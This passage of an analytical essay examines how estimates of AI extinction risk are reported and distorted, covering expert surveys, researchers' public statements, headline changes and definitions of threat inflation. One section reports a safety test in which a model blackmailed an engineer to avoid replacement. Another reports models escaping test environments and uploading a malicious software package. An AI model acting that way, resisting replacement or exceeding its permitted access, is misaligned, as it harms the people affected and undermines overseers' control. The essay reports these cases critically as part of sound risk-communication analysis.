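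Forecasters' answers can also be quoted selectively. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of the experts on the institute's panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In the panel's next survey a few weeks later, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The two results are compatible, but anyone who hears only one will have the wrong idea of the panel's views.

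### Whether the questions themselves promote alarm

Some researchers object to the survey itself as well as to how people quote it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their complaints in early 2024. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many were written from the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer", and some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

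Dietterich's point about assumptions is reasonable, but the answers don't suggest that assuming such machines will exist raised the estimates. The mean answer was 9% on the question about five outcomes, which includes that assumption, and between 14% and 19% on the three direct questions about extinction, which don't include it.

His broader complaint is harder to answer. AI Impacts asked about extinction three times in slightly different words but never asked separately about the chance of a golden age, which gives reporters alarming numbers and few hopeful ones to put beside them. But the question about five outcomes treats good and bad alike, and half of the participants considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question about extinction.

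Other critics worry about who replied. In 2023, 15% of the people whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Of those who got the most general question about extinction, 47% put the chance at 10% or more. Among everyone contacted, the true share would be 7% if all the people who didn't take part would have answered below 10%, and 92% if they would all have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but the range is so wide that we can't judge from the response rate alone whether the result is right.

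In October 2025, Grace published a long reply to the criticisms in AI Impacts' FAQ. The survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so worried researchers had no obvious reason to reply more often than others. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. The 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, and another large survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%.

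Her best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Hardly anyone in that group can have joined the survey because they feared extinction, yet their median estimate was also 5%, so it is very unlikely that worried volunteers produced the result.

Some of the survey's answers also rest on little prior thought. A person who can't remember thinking about a subject and then puts its probability at 5% may be choosing a round number that sounds small but not dismissive. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Grace doesn't dispute that the numbers are rough, but she argues that the survey disproves the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. If that idea were true, she says, the public would have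 a strong reason to relax.

In Scientific American, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply to the survey than busy senior ones. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to people's estimates of an extremely bad outcome. But Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and we don't know how the people who publish there would have answered.

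Critics also object that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Her reply addresses the suspicion that she tilted the results on purpose, but not the possibility that people who worry about AI also agree on which questions are worth asking.

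### Choosing whom to ask

A speaker can mislead even when reporting all of a group's answers, because the choice of group largely determines the result. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had chosen to attend an event about extinction from AI, and their mean answer was 50.5% before the talk.

The 59 safety leaders are a more difficult case, because they know the subject far better than most people. But people who think the danger is negligible rarely spend their careers on it, and even fewer are invited to a summit about it. Similarly, a survey of clergy would find a high average probability that God exists, which wouldn't settle the question, though their years of study should still count for something. The organisers of the safety leaders' survey said that their respondents were self-selected and probably more concerned than others. The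 wording "AI safety leaders put the risk at 25%" preserves part of that warning, at least for readers who realise what "safety leader" implies, while "Experts put the risk at 25%" omits it.

The same problem can be less obvious. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This may explain part of the gap between the experts' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, but people may also attend such meetings because they have already studied the risks and found them serious.

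In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. These figures are useful for studying why people disagree, but they don't measure how common either view is. Quoting the 20% as "what experts think" would present one side of a sample chosen for disagreement as the view of experts in general.

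The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts' and superforecasters' forecasts on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. A speaker who quotes only one group's estimate therefore needs a reason other than its track record.

Speakers have the most control over how expert opinion appears when they quote very few experts. The Conversation quoted Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades, then asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Another editor could easily have found five who all said yes, but a reader could still take the result as the majority view among experts.

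### Hinton's two numbers

The same person can give both high and low estimates. Hinton's usual figure is 10% to 20%. In TechSpot's report, this is the chance that AI systems "will take over", which is not quite the same as killing everyone. But the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him as saying in 2024 that he thinks the risk of the existential threat is "more than 50 percent".

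Both quotations are genuine. In the same 2024 answer, Hinton explained that he doesn't usually give the higher figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that he considers 10% to 20% plausible once he takes into account the opinions of everyone he knows. The website stops quoting him before that explanation.

Most people reading a web page want to know how likely Hinton thinks disaster is, all things considered, which is 10% to 20%. The higher number is better for averaging several experts' estimates, because figures that already take colleagues' views into account would count those views twice, but hardly any readers are doing this. A fair version would say that his own instinct is above 50%, but that he lowers it out of respect for people who disagree.

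The same web page lists other prominent scientists, and many of its numbers measure different things. Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the creation of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that time. Bengio's 20% was for a "catastrophic" outcome. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his figure above 80% and said it had been about 20% two years earlier. Everyone on the list signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so the list excludes scientists who refused to sign. The page mentions LeCun only as having shared a prize with Hinton and Bengio.

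The page calls itself a collection of comments on catastrophe and says that everyone on it signed the statement. A careful reader can work out from this how its makers chose the names, but someone scrolling quickly past a dozen famous scientists will conclude that the whole field thinks this way. The page's footnote criticises people in Silicon Valley for trading such numbers "like baseball cards", but still advises readers to take them as experts throughout the field reporting an emergency. Readers would need to hear from the rest of the field to draw that conclusion.

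### When a high estimate can stand alone

Quoting one high estimate by itself is fair when the audience wants to know what that person thinks. When the head of alignment science at a leading AI company publicly puts the risk of extinction above 10%, his view is news because of his job, and reporters can mention it without citing a survey. They do have to name him and say what outcome he meant. Attributing the estimate to "insiders" rather than "an Anthropic researcher" would suggest that many people share it.

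One estimate is also enough to refute a universal claim. If a minister says that no serious scientist believes AI could kill us all, Hinton's opinion alone proves the minister wrong. It doesn't matter that the person citing Hinton looked for the most worried scientist available, because the minister claimed that no such scientist existed. Grace's defence of her survey works the same way, but with thousands of people. The mistake is to move from "some serious scientists believe this" to "serious scientists believe this". The second claim is about what scientists typically believe, so supporting it requires a sample that wasn't chosen for its answers.

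A high figure can also serve as an upper limit, as long as the speaker says so. "None of AI Impacts' questions about extinction drew a median above 10%" is a fair sentence, and it reassures people even though it cites the highest of those medians. Engineers and insurers do something similar when they plan for the worst credible case. But the label has to stay with the figure when others repeat it. People soon shorten "estimates go as high as 50%" to "estimates of 50%", which presents an upper limit as a forecast.

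Campaigners may not need the highest estimates. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would justify shutting down the entire field of AI. If that is right, the researchers' median is enough, and quoting estimates of 50% or 80% adds fear without strengthening the argument. Even the lowest median in the table above, a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people, is equivalent to about 30 million expected deaths, more than the population of Australia. A campaigner who says "even the superforecasters, who were much less worried than the experts, gave figures that imply this" has quoted only one number, but has told the audience which end of the range it comes from and still given them a good reason to worry.

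## Leaving out conditions, time limits and uncertainty

Even a representative estimate can mislead people if it reaches them without its qualifiers. Imagine a forecaster who says, "If companies build superintelligence by 2036, I think there's a one-in-ten chance that it will kill everyone, though I could easily be wrong." (Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything.)

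A reporter who drops the "if" from a forecast presents a conditional estimate as an overall one, which can make the danger look much more likely than the forecaster thinks it is. If the reporter omits "by 2036", readers have to assume a date. If the reporter writes "cause a disaster" instead of "kill everyone", readers can't tell whether anybody survives. The choice between "could" and "will" matters even more, because "AI could kill everyone" is true even if the chance is one in a million. Without the words that mark it as a guess, the forecaster's estimate sounds like a measurement. Reports of experiments can also leave out the set-up, which matters because an AI system may behave differently outside an artificial test.

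Real warnings often include several of these qualifiers. When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and that most people "could die" if that happens, according to Axios. Shortening this to "OpenAI board member expects AI to kill most people" would remove both conditions and the word "could".

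### What three Anthropic researchers wrote

Coxon's resignation post of 8 September 2026 mainly described his colleagues' views. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him at length, along with two Anthropic employees who backed him.

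Hubinger replied within hours that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He later explained that the risk from existing models was "low" and that he worried about AI improving itself until it threatened humanity, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote more broadly of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

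| | Whose belief | Outcome | Time limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "The people building AI" | Everyone dies | End of the decade | None |
| Hubinger, for his colleagues | "We" | Everyone dies | None | None |
| Hubinger, for himself | His own | Everyone dies | Next ten years | More than 10% |
| Marks | "AI developers" | Extinction or something similarly bad | "The next few years" | None |

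The only number in these rows is Hubinger's personal estimate. He stated it without conditions, so it presumably already allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in time. A reporter who leaves out superintelligence therefore doesn't change the estimate, but readers may conclude that the danger comes from the chatbots they already use, which Hubinger went on to deny.

### How the coverage changed their words

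Axios summed up the three posts as a warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade". That matches Coxon's time limit but not Hubinger's, which runs until September 2036. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) retold the Axios report as a warning from all three researchers that AI could kill everyone on Earth before the decade was over. If the danger were spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's 10% chance by September 2036 would mean only about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may think most of the risk comes early, but he didn't say so.

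Most of the headlines gave Hubinger's number. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) both kept his cautious-sounding "could", which muddles the claim. A 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a 10% chance that it becomes able to, and it might never do so. Hubinger almost certainly meant a 10% chance that it *will*, though his own wording ("it is >10%") was ambiguous. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) and *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the word and came closer to his meaning. *AI researchers 'earnestly believe' it could kill all humans* (Jones, 2026), a CBC story that a Canadian radio station reposted, had no number in its headline.

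| Headline | Number | Time limit | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | "More than 10%" | "In the next 10 years" | One safety researcher |
| McGreevy, Fox Business | "Over 10%" | "Within next decade" | One researcher |
| Maxwell, SFist | "10%" | "Within 10 Years" | One researcher |
| CBS News | "More than 10%" | Missing | One researcher |
| Slashdot | "More Than 10%" | Missing | One researcher |
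| Jones, CBC | Missing | "Within the next decade" | "AI researchers" |

None of the six headlines mentions superintelligence or future systems. The CBC headline also attributed Hubinger's personal time limit to the whole group. He had said "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" about it happening in the next decade.

Fox Business gave the same article a second title for browsers, in which a "senior Anthropic official admits" that the extinction risk is greater than 10%. This title omits the time limit, but "admits" is worse because it implies that an opinion is a fact the company had been hiding.

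Some writers added conditions that their sources had not stated. Maxwell's summary reported that current risks are low, which few others did, but then said the 10% applied "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post contained no such condition. Adding it weakens his claim, because a reader who expects proper safeguards can stop worrying. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) did something similar with Coxon, reporting that he believes AI could kill us all "without regulation". He probably does believe this, but in the sentence TMZ paraphrased, he was describing what his colleagues think.

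PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* toned down his words further. It changed "the people building AI" to "some" of them, and "kill us all" to "threaten human life", which could also describe a danger to only a few people. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* went the other way, presenting an employee's estimate of a danger as a threat by the company.

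Fortune and Axios each left out a different qualifier when they quoted Marks. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity, but ended the quotation before the words "or similarly bad outcomes" (*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Axios included those words but didn't mention that he was speaking in a personal capacity.

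The day after resigning, Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that today's AI is no threat to civilisation, but that he is frightened by how fast it is improving. TMZ opened its report with this point. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, centred the story on the distinction between present and future systems, and CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) conveyed it in a headline with the single word "grow".

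Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, watched the interview and wrote a rebuttal, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). The full title includes "by 2030", which is fair because that was Coxon's time limit. But Coxon had reported that AI *could* kill everyone, and "it isn't going to" contradicts "it could" only if the chance is close to zero.

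The article is more careful than its title. Marcus argues that even a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would need a way to kill every last person, and says he has never seen anyone on the doomers' side explain this with any sophistication. This objection does not rule out a lesser catastrophe. He also reprints Hubinger's post in full and distinguishes Coxon's account of what people inside the laboratories believe from the question of whether they are right. Coxon can testify to their beliefs because he worked there for about three years, but Marcus complains that the media rarely make this distinction.

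### Amodei's 25%

When Hubinger's post caused an uproar, Axios pointed out that influential people had been saying similar things for years. It cited Hinton's 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, and Amodei's 2025 statement to Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

Axios quoted Amodei's words, so attentive readers can see that he didn't mention extinction. His phrase "really, really badly" would also cover a permanent AI-assisted dictatorship or a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. But the article was about extinction, and the figures before his were about extinction or an unnamed "risk", so most people will assume that Anthropic's chief executive sees a one-in-four chance of everyone dying.

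To turn his figure into an extinction estimate, readers would need to know what share of the bad outcomes he has in mind would kill everyone. If it is one in five, his extinction estimate is 5%, and if it is nine in ten, it is 22.5%. He hasn't said, and he gave no time limit either. Nolan's article called the 10% median from one of AI Impacts' 2022 survey questions "close to" Hubinger's figure, although that question had no time limit and included outcomes that people survive.

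### The year in the title of "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI companies keep racing and AI kills humanity in 2030, and another in which they slow down and people survive.

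AI 2027 does not place the end of the world in 2027 in either of its endings, but someone who knows only the title could easily believe that its authors expected it then. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for the technology to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added to the website in November 2025.

The most likely year for such AI to arrive can still have a low probability. Suppose someone gives its arrival an 8% chance in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total probability first passes 50%. This person thinks there is a 77% chance that it arrives after 2027.

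By the time of the note, Kokotajlo's own estimate was around 2030, with "lots of uncertainty". A few weeks after the note, he and his colleagues published an update with later dates for AI milestones. The *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", although the update gave no date for humanity's destruction.

A scenario needs dates, and writing one is reasonable because a concrete story lets readers find the step they disagree with. The authors also published their forecasts separately from the beginning. But they chose the title, and they must have known that far more people would hear it than would read about medians and modes.

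### The blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic published the results of safety tests on its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The researchers let it read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when its replacement supposedly shared its values.

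Anthropic said it had designed the test so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with the people in charge. A month later, the company published similar tests of sixteen models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and one of Google's models had a blackmail rate of 96%, but Anthropic wrote that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

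TechCrunch's headline in May, "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", states the trigger but omits that the scenario was fictional. Readers will picture engineers being threatened in real life, and the 84% blackmail rate makes it sound as if this happens most of the time. That rate applies only to the test and doesn't show how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

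Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised this line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when enthusiastic researchers saw sentences in what may have been imitation and luck. They found the same faults in studies of AI "scheming": too much reliance on striking anecdotes, too few control conditions, weak theory, and a habit of describing the systems in terms of human motives. The word "blackmail" suggests that the model wanted to survive, but it may have been taking a hint from its instructions or finishing a story with an obvious plot.

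That criticism is right about motives and frequency, but an artificial test can still prove that something is possible. This test, though contrived, showed that a leading model can threaten a person despite its safety training, which someone could reasonably have thought impossible before 2025. If a model sends an engineer's emails to his wife, it makes little difference to him whether the model "wanted" anything.

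The set-up matters just as much when describing real incidents. Nolan quotes Marks as writing that models from several developers had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" and into real companies. This is a fair description of OpenAI's models, which got round the controls isolating them in July 2026. It fits Anthropic's incidents less well because, Gonzales reports, someone had mistakenly connected those test environments to the open internet. The models were also running without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic replayed the situation and told the model unambiguously that it was affecting the real internet, the model mostly stopped.

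Anthropic had also left out a qualifier, which made its account more reassuring. It first said the models appeared to believe that everything was part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this statement, saying it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed. It had looked more closely and found models discounting signs that the systems were real.

### Whether to give a number at all

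Some critics think a figure like Hubinger's is misleading even with qualifiers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that stating a probability implies expertise. In Gold's view, people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, but no such expertise exists.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on, because there are no past cases to count and no theory of AI development to calculate from. They call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". On this view, anyone who gives a single number overstates what they know, because even its first digit has no firm basis.

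Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that their estimates of extinction risk are reliable. Suppose two people forecast disasters that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. One always says 1%, which is a hundred times too high, and the other gets the probability exactly right. Both will seem accurate nearly every time, because the disaster almost never happens. Even if 300 such disasters failed to occur, the first forecaster could still just about plausibly say she had been lucky, since there would be a 5% chance of that if her estimates were right. There won't be 300 separate extinction risks to test forecasts against. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates.

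The usual reply is that people who give up numbers have to use words, and words hide disagreement. In 1951, CIA analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", without noticing that they disagreed about how likely it was. When Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

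It is hard to discuss extinction risk without estimating its probability. The AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects calls estimating annihilation "useless", but he also says that he puts the chance of complete extinction so low that it isn't worth discussing. That is also an estimate, and it is harder to dispute than Hubinger's because he doesn't say how low.

Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different uses of the number. "More than 10%" is good evidence of what Hubinger believes but weak evidence of the actual risk. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* puts it, such probabilities "are not measurements". A law that assumed a 10% risk would treat his opinion as a measurement.

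Speakers can reduce the false precision by saying how easily they might change their minds. "I'd say 10%, but it wouldn't surprise me if I said 2% or 40% in two years' time" gives others a number to dispute and makes clear that it is tentative. Hendrycks, whose estimate rose from about 20% to above 80% in two years, could truthfully have said something like this at the start.

### What admitting uncertainty costs

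Many speakers leave out their doubts because they fear losing the audience's trust. The best-known test of this fear is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, 5,780 participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others saw the figure with a verbal warning that it might be higher or lower.

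People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Psychologists commonly call a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation small. With a difference of that size, about 56% of the time a randomly chosen reader who saw no uncertainty would be more trusting than one who saw it, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

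However, statisticians can measure unemployment but not extinction. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on communicating scientific uncertainty in 2020 and found that the effects depended on the kind of uncertainty. Ranges and margins of error did no harm and sometimes helped. Telling people that scientists disagree often did harm, and most of what can be reported about AI extinction is disagreement.

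In a 2019 study of sea-level forecasts by Lauren Howe and colleagues, Americans trusted climate scientists more when the scientists gave a best and a worst case along with their prediction, but not when they added only the worst case. The gain disappeared when the scientists also admitted that storm surges made the full consequences impossible to predict. An honest AI forecaster has to make a similar admission nearly every time, so she probably can't expect to gain trust by it.

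A campaigner who includes the uncertainties may also win less support. John Kerr and colleagues (2022) gave British participants either a persuasive message in favour of nuclear power or a balanced one that included risks and uncertainties. People found the balanced message more trustworthy, particularly if they had been neutral or hostile beforehand, but those who read the persuasive message were more in favour of nuclear power afterwards. In a similar experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, the two messages did equally well on trust and support. Schneider's bind between honesty and effectiveness is therefore real, but honest campaigners risk losing agreement much more than credibility.

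### When someone else removes the qualifier

Hubinger never said that AI would probably kill everyone by 2030. Writers who remove a qualifier are responsible for removing it, so he can't be blamed for every headline. The Raw Story writer could have found Hubinger's real time limit in the Axios article, a few lines below the summary that left it out.

Speakers tend to underestimate their influence over how journalists report their claims. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research from British universities with the studies they described and the news stories that followed. When a press release applied results from animals to humans without justification, 86% of the news stories did the same, compared with 10% when the release did not. The study was observational, so some of the difference may have other causes, but the journalists seem mostly to have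 repeated exaggerations from the press releases. The exaggerated releases also got little or no extra coverage.

A speaker should therefore be held responsible for cuts by others that she could have predicted. Schneider could not have foreseen that Simon would print words he had never said. But anyone who posts on X knows that people will share one post without the next, and Hubinger put his reassurance about current models outside the post that went viral. That post had 37.2 million views by the time Marcus reprinted it a day later. Hubinger also left readers to infer that he was afraid of superintelligence, since he mentioned it only as something Anthropic had no plan for.

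He could have written, "I think there's a more than 10% chance that a future superintelligence, not today's AI, kills everyone by 2036." That sentence is about as long as the ones he posted. A reporter could still shorten it, but only by visibly cutting the quotation, and would then be solely at fault.

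## Threat inflation: the definitions and where they draw the line

Even if every reporter had kept Hubinger's qualifiers, a critic could still complain that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is far too high, and that publishing it frightened people more than the danger warrants. Scholars of international security call this threat inflation. They have mostly studied governments seeking public support for wars and weapons, and their definitions lead to different verdicts on the same warning.

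### Four definitions

In the essay collection *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, editors Thrall and Cramer (2009) define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". A disinterested analysis is an assessment by competent people with no stake in the answer. Because the definition includes urgency, a speaker can inflate a threat by saying it is closer than it is, even without overstating its size. The editors offer the definition as a common starting point and concede that many scholars, including several of their contributors, find it imperfect.

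Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, studied the American government's case for invading Iraq and came up with four marks that distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution. Any one of them is enough:

- **Implausible claims.** The speaker goes "beyond the range of ambiguity that disinterested experts would credit as plausible".
- **A worst-case pattern.** The speaker consistently asserts the worst on factual questions that have little or nothing to do with one another, which honest analysis would rarely produce.
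- **Double standards.** The speaker judges evidence for the worst case more leniently than evidence against it.
- **Circular reasoning.** In Kaufmann's example, officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had banned weapons, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Benjamin Friedman defines threat inflation as "speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger" and adds that it need not involve lying. He imagines someone warning skiers on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by describing how snow buried helicopter skiers in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may be true, but the speaker hasn't mentioned that an avalanche in New Hampshire's mountains is very unlikely. Friedman says American leaders often do the same with worst-case scenarios, describing a dangerous possibility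 without mentioning its probability.

Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves the term "threat inflation" for "knowingly exaggerating the magnitude of a threat to achieve a persuasive goal". He uses "threat emphasis" for cases where a speaker sincerely believes a threat is massive and appeals to fear so that people will act. Rosenberg thinks politicians should never inflate threats, but warns that sincere emphasis can also do damage, because speakers can't control what others do with the fear they arouse. After President Truman warned of communism around the world, his opponents used his own argument to attack him for doing too little in China.

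### The speaker's mind, the claim or the effect

For Rosenberg, inflation depends on what the speaker believes, which has odd results. Suppose the full evidence supports a 5% risk of extinction. By this standard, a campaigner who believes the risk is 1% but says 5% has inflated the threat, although she has given her audience the right number. A campaigner who believes it is 90% but says 50% has not, although his audience may end up ten times too worried. Rosenberg also admits that inflation and emphasis are hard to tell apart without knowing a speaker's intentions. The distinction is useful for deciding how much to blame someone, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe a warning.

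Readers can apply Kaufmann's marks of threat inflation by examining the claims and the reasoning behind them, without guessing at motives. Kaufmann did think that the officials in his case had chosen their evidence for its political usefulness. He quotes one of them as saying "We were not lying" and calling it "just a matter of emphasis". Under his definition, that defence fails even if the official was sincere.

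Friedman's definition concerns the impression a speaker gives, so whether a message counts as threat inflation depends on the audience. The same avalanche stories would be good advice for someone about to board the helicopter. Of the four definitions, this one is closest to treating exaggeration as a gap between belief and evidence. Friedman also believes that leaders mostly mislead the public on purpose, but he gives this as a reason they inflate threats and doesn't include it in the definition.

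Thrall and Cramer define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The definition doesn't specify whether elites must know that the concern is excessive, and contributors to their book disagree about this. According to a review by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, Kaufmann and Cramer describe deliberate inflation, while Robert Jervis attributes the same overestimate to an honest reading of ambiguous evidence.

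### Four warnings, four definitions

Applying all four definitions to the same four messages makes their differences clearer. The first message is the 2023 open letter that called for making extinction risk a global priority. The second is the bare sentence "AI could kill everyone". The third is "Experts put the risk at 99%", from a campaigner who knows that the figure is Yampolskiy's and that most experts give far lower estimates. The fourth is Hubinger's sincere personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade.

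| Message | Thrall and Cramer | Kaufmann | Friedman | Rosenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 open letter | Disputed, because critics reject the urgency | No | Possibly, because it gives no probability | No, if the signatories meant it |
| "AI could kill everyone" | Depends how much concern the speaker wants to create | No, if it stands alone | Yes, if the real probability is low | Depends what the speaker believes |
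| "Experts put the risk at 99%" | Yes, unless the typical estimate justifies as much concern | Yes | Yes, unless Yampolskiy is right | Only if the speaker thinks the risk is lower |
| A sincere "more than 10%" | Depends on the benchmark | Not because of the figure alone | Depends on the real danger | No, this is threat emphasis |

The open letter is hardest to judge by Thrall and Cramer's definition, because its signatories made a claim about priority and critics disputed that claim. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) grants that recent advances may have made a rogue AI more likely. But it argues that other risks from AI are as important and much more urgent, because a reckless or malicious person using AI is likely to be able to do the same harm as a rogue AI much earlier. If that is right, the signatories asked for too much urgency about one danger, even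 if they were right about its size.

Like the ski-slope warning, "AI could kill everyone" offers a possibility without a probability. But we can fault the avalanche stories only because we know that avalanches are rare on beginners' slopes in New Hampshire. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI, so nobody can say whether the AI warning exaggerates the danger. Applying Friedman's definition therefore requires a disinterested analysis, even though the definition doesn't mention one.

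The 99% message counts as threat inflation under more of the definitions than any other message, but it can fall outside two of them. If the campaigner believes extinction is 99% likely, she isn't exaggerating the threat as she sees it, so she hasn't inflated it by Rosenberg's definition. She has still been dishonest, because she misrepresented the experts. Thrall and Cramer's definition measures concern, not belief. If a disinterested analyst agreed that even a 5% risk would justify shutting down the whole field, quoting 99% to win support for a shutdown would create no more concern than the evidence justifies. Kaufmann's definition is therefore the most reliable of the four for warnings that misstate what experts think.

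None of the definitions of threat inflation clearly applies to Hubinger. Applying two of them requires knowing how large the danger is, or at least what a disinterested analyst would say about it.

### Who counts as disinterested

To show that a warning is out of proportion to a risk, a critic needs some idea of how large the risk is. Writers on technology policy have borrowed the term "threat inflation" without solving this problem. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) applied Thrall and Cramer's definition to fears about the internet, describing inflated claims as false or "greatly blown out of proportion relative to the risk in question". *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* extends the charge to talk of extinction from AI, though it grants that many of AI's critics argue levelheadedly.

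This objection is common even in security policy. Thrall and Cramer describe a school of scholars, the realists, who think that most apparent inflation is disagreement about worst cases. Governments can't know one another's plans, so many readings of a threat are reasonable, and it often becomes clear only afterwards which ones were implausible. Weapons inspectors eventually searched Iraq, but after human extinction nobody would be left to judge the warnings, and survival wouldn't prove that a 10% estimate of the risk was wrong.

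Kaufmann's standard of plausibility is meant to allow for such uncertainty, but the expert estimates collected in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) range from 0% to nearly 100%. If one expert's belief is enough to make a claim plausible, no estimate can be inflated, but if every expert must find it reasonable, every estimate is inflated, because LeCun and Yampolskiy would reject each other's. The sensible standard is somewhere in between, perhaps a view that most informed people would accept as reasonable even if they don't share it. In the big surveys, researchers were asked for their own probabilities rather than which other estimates they considered reasonable.

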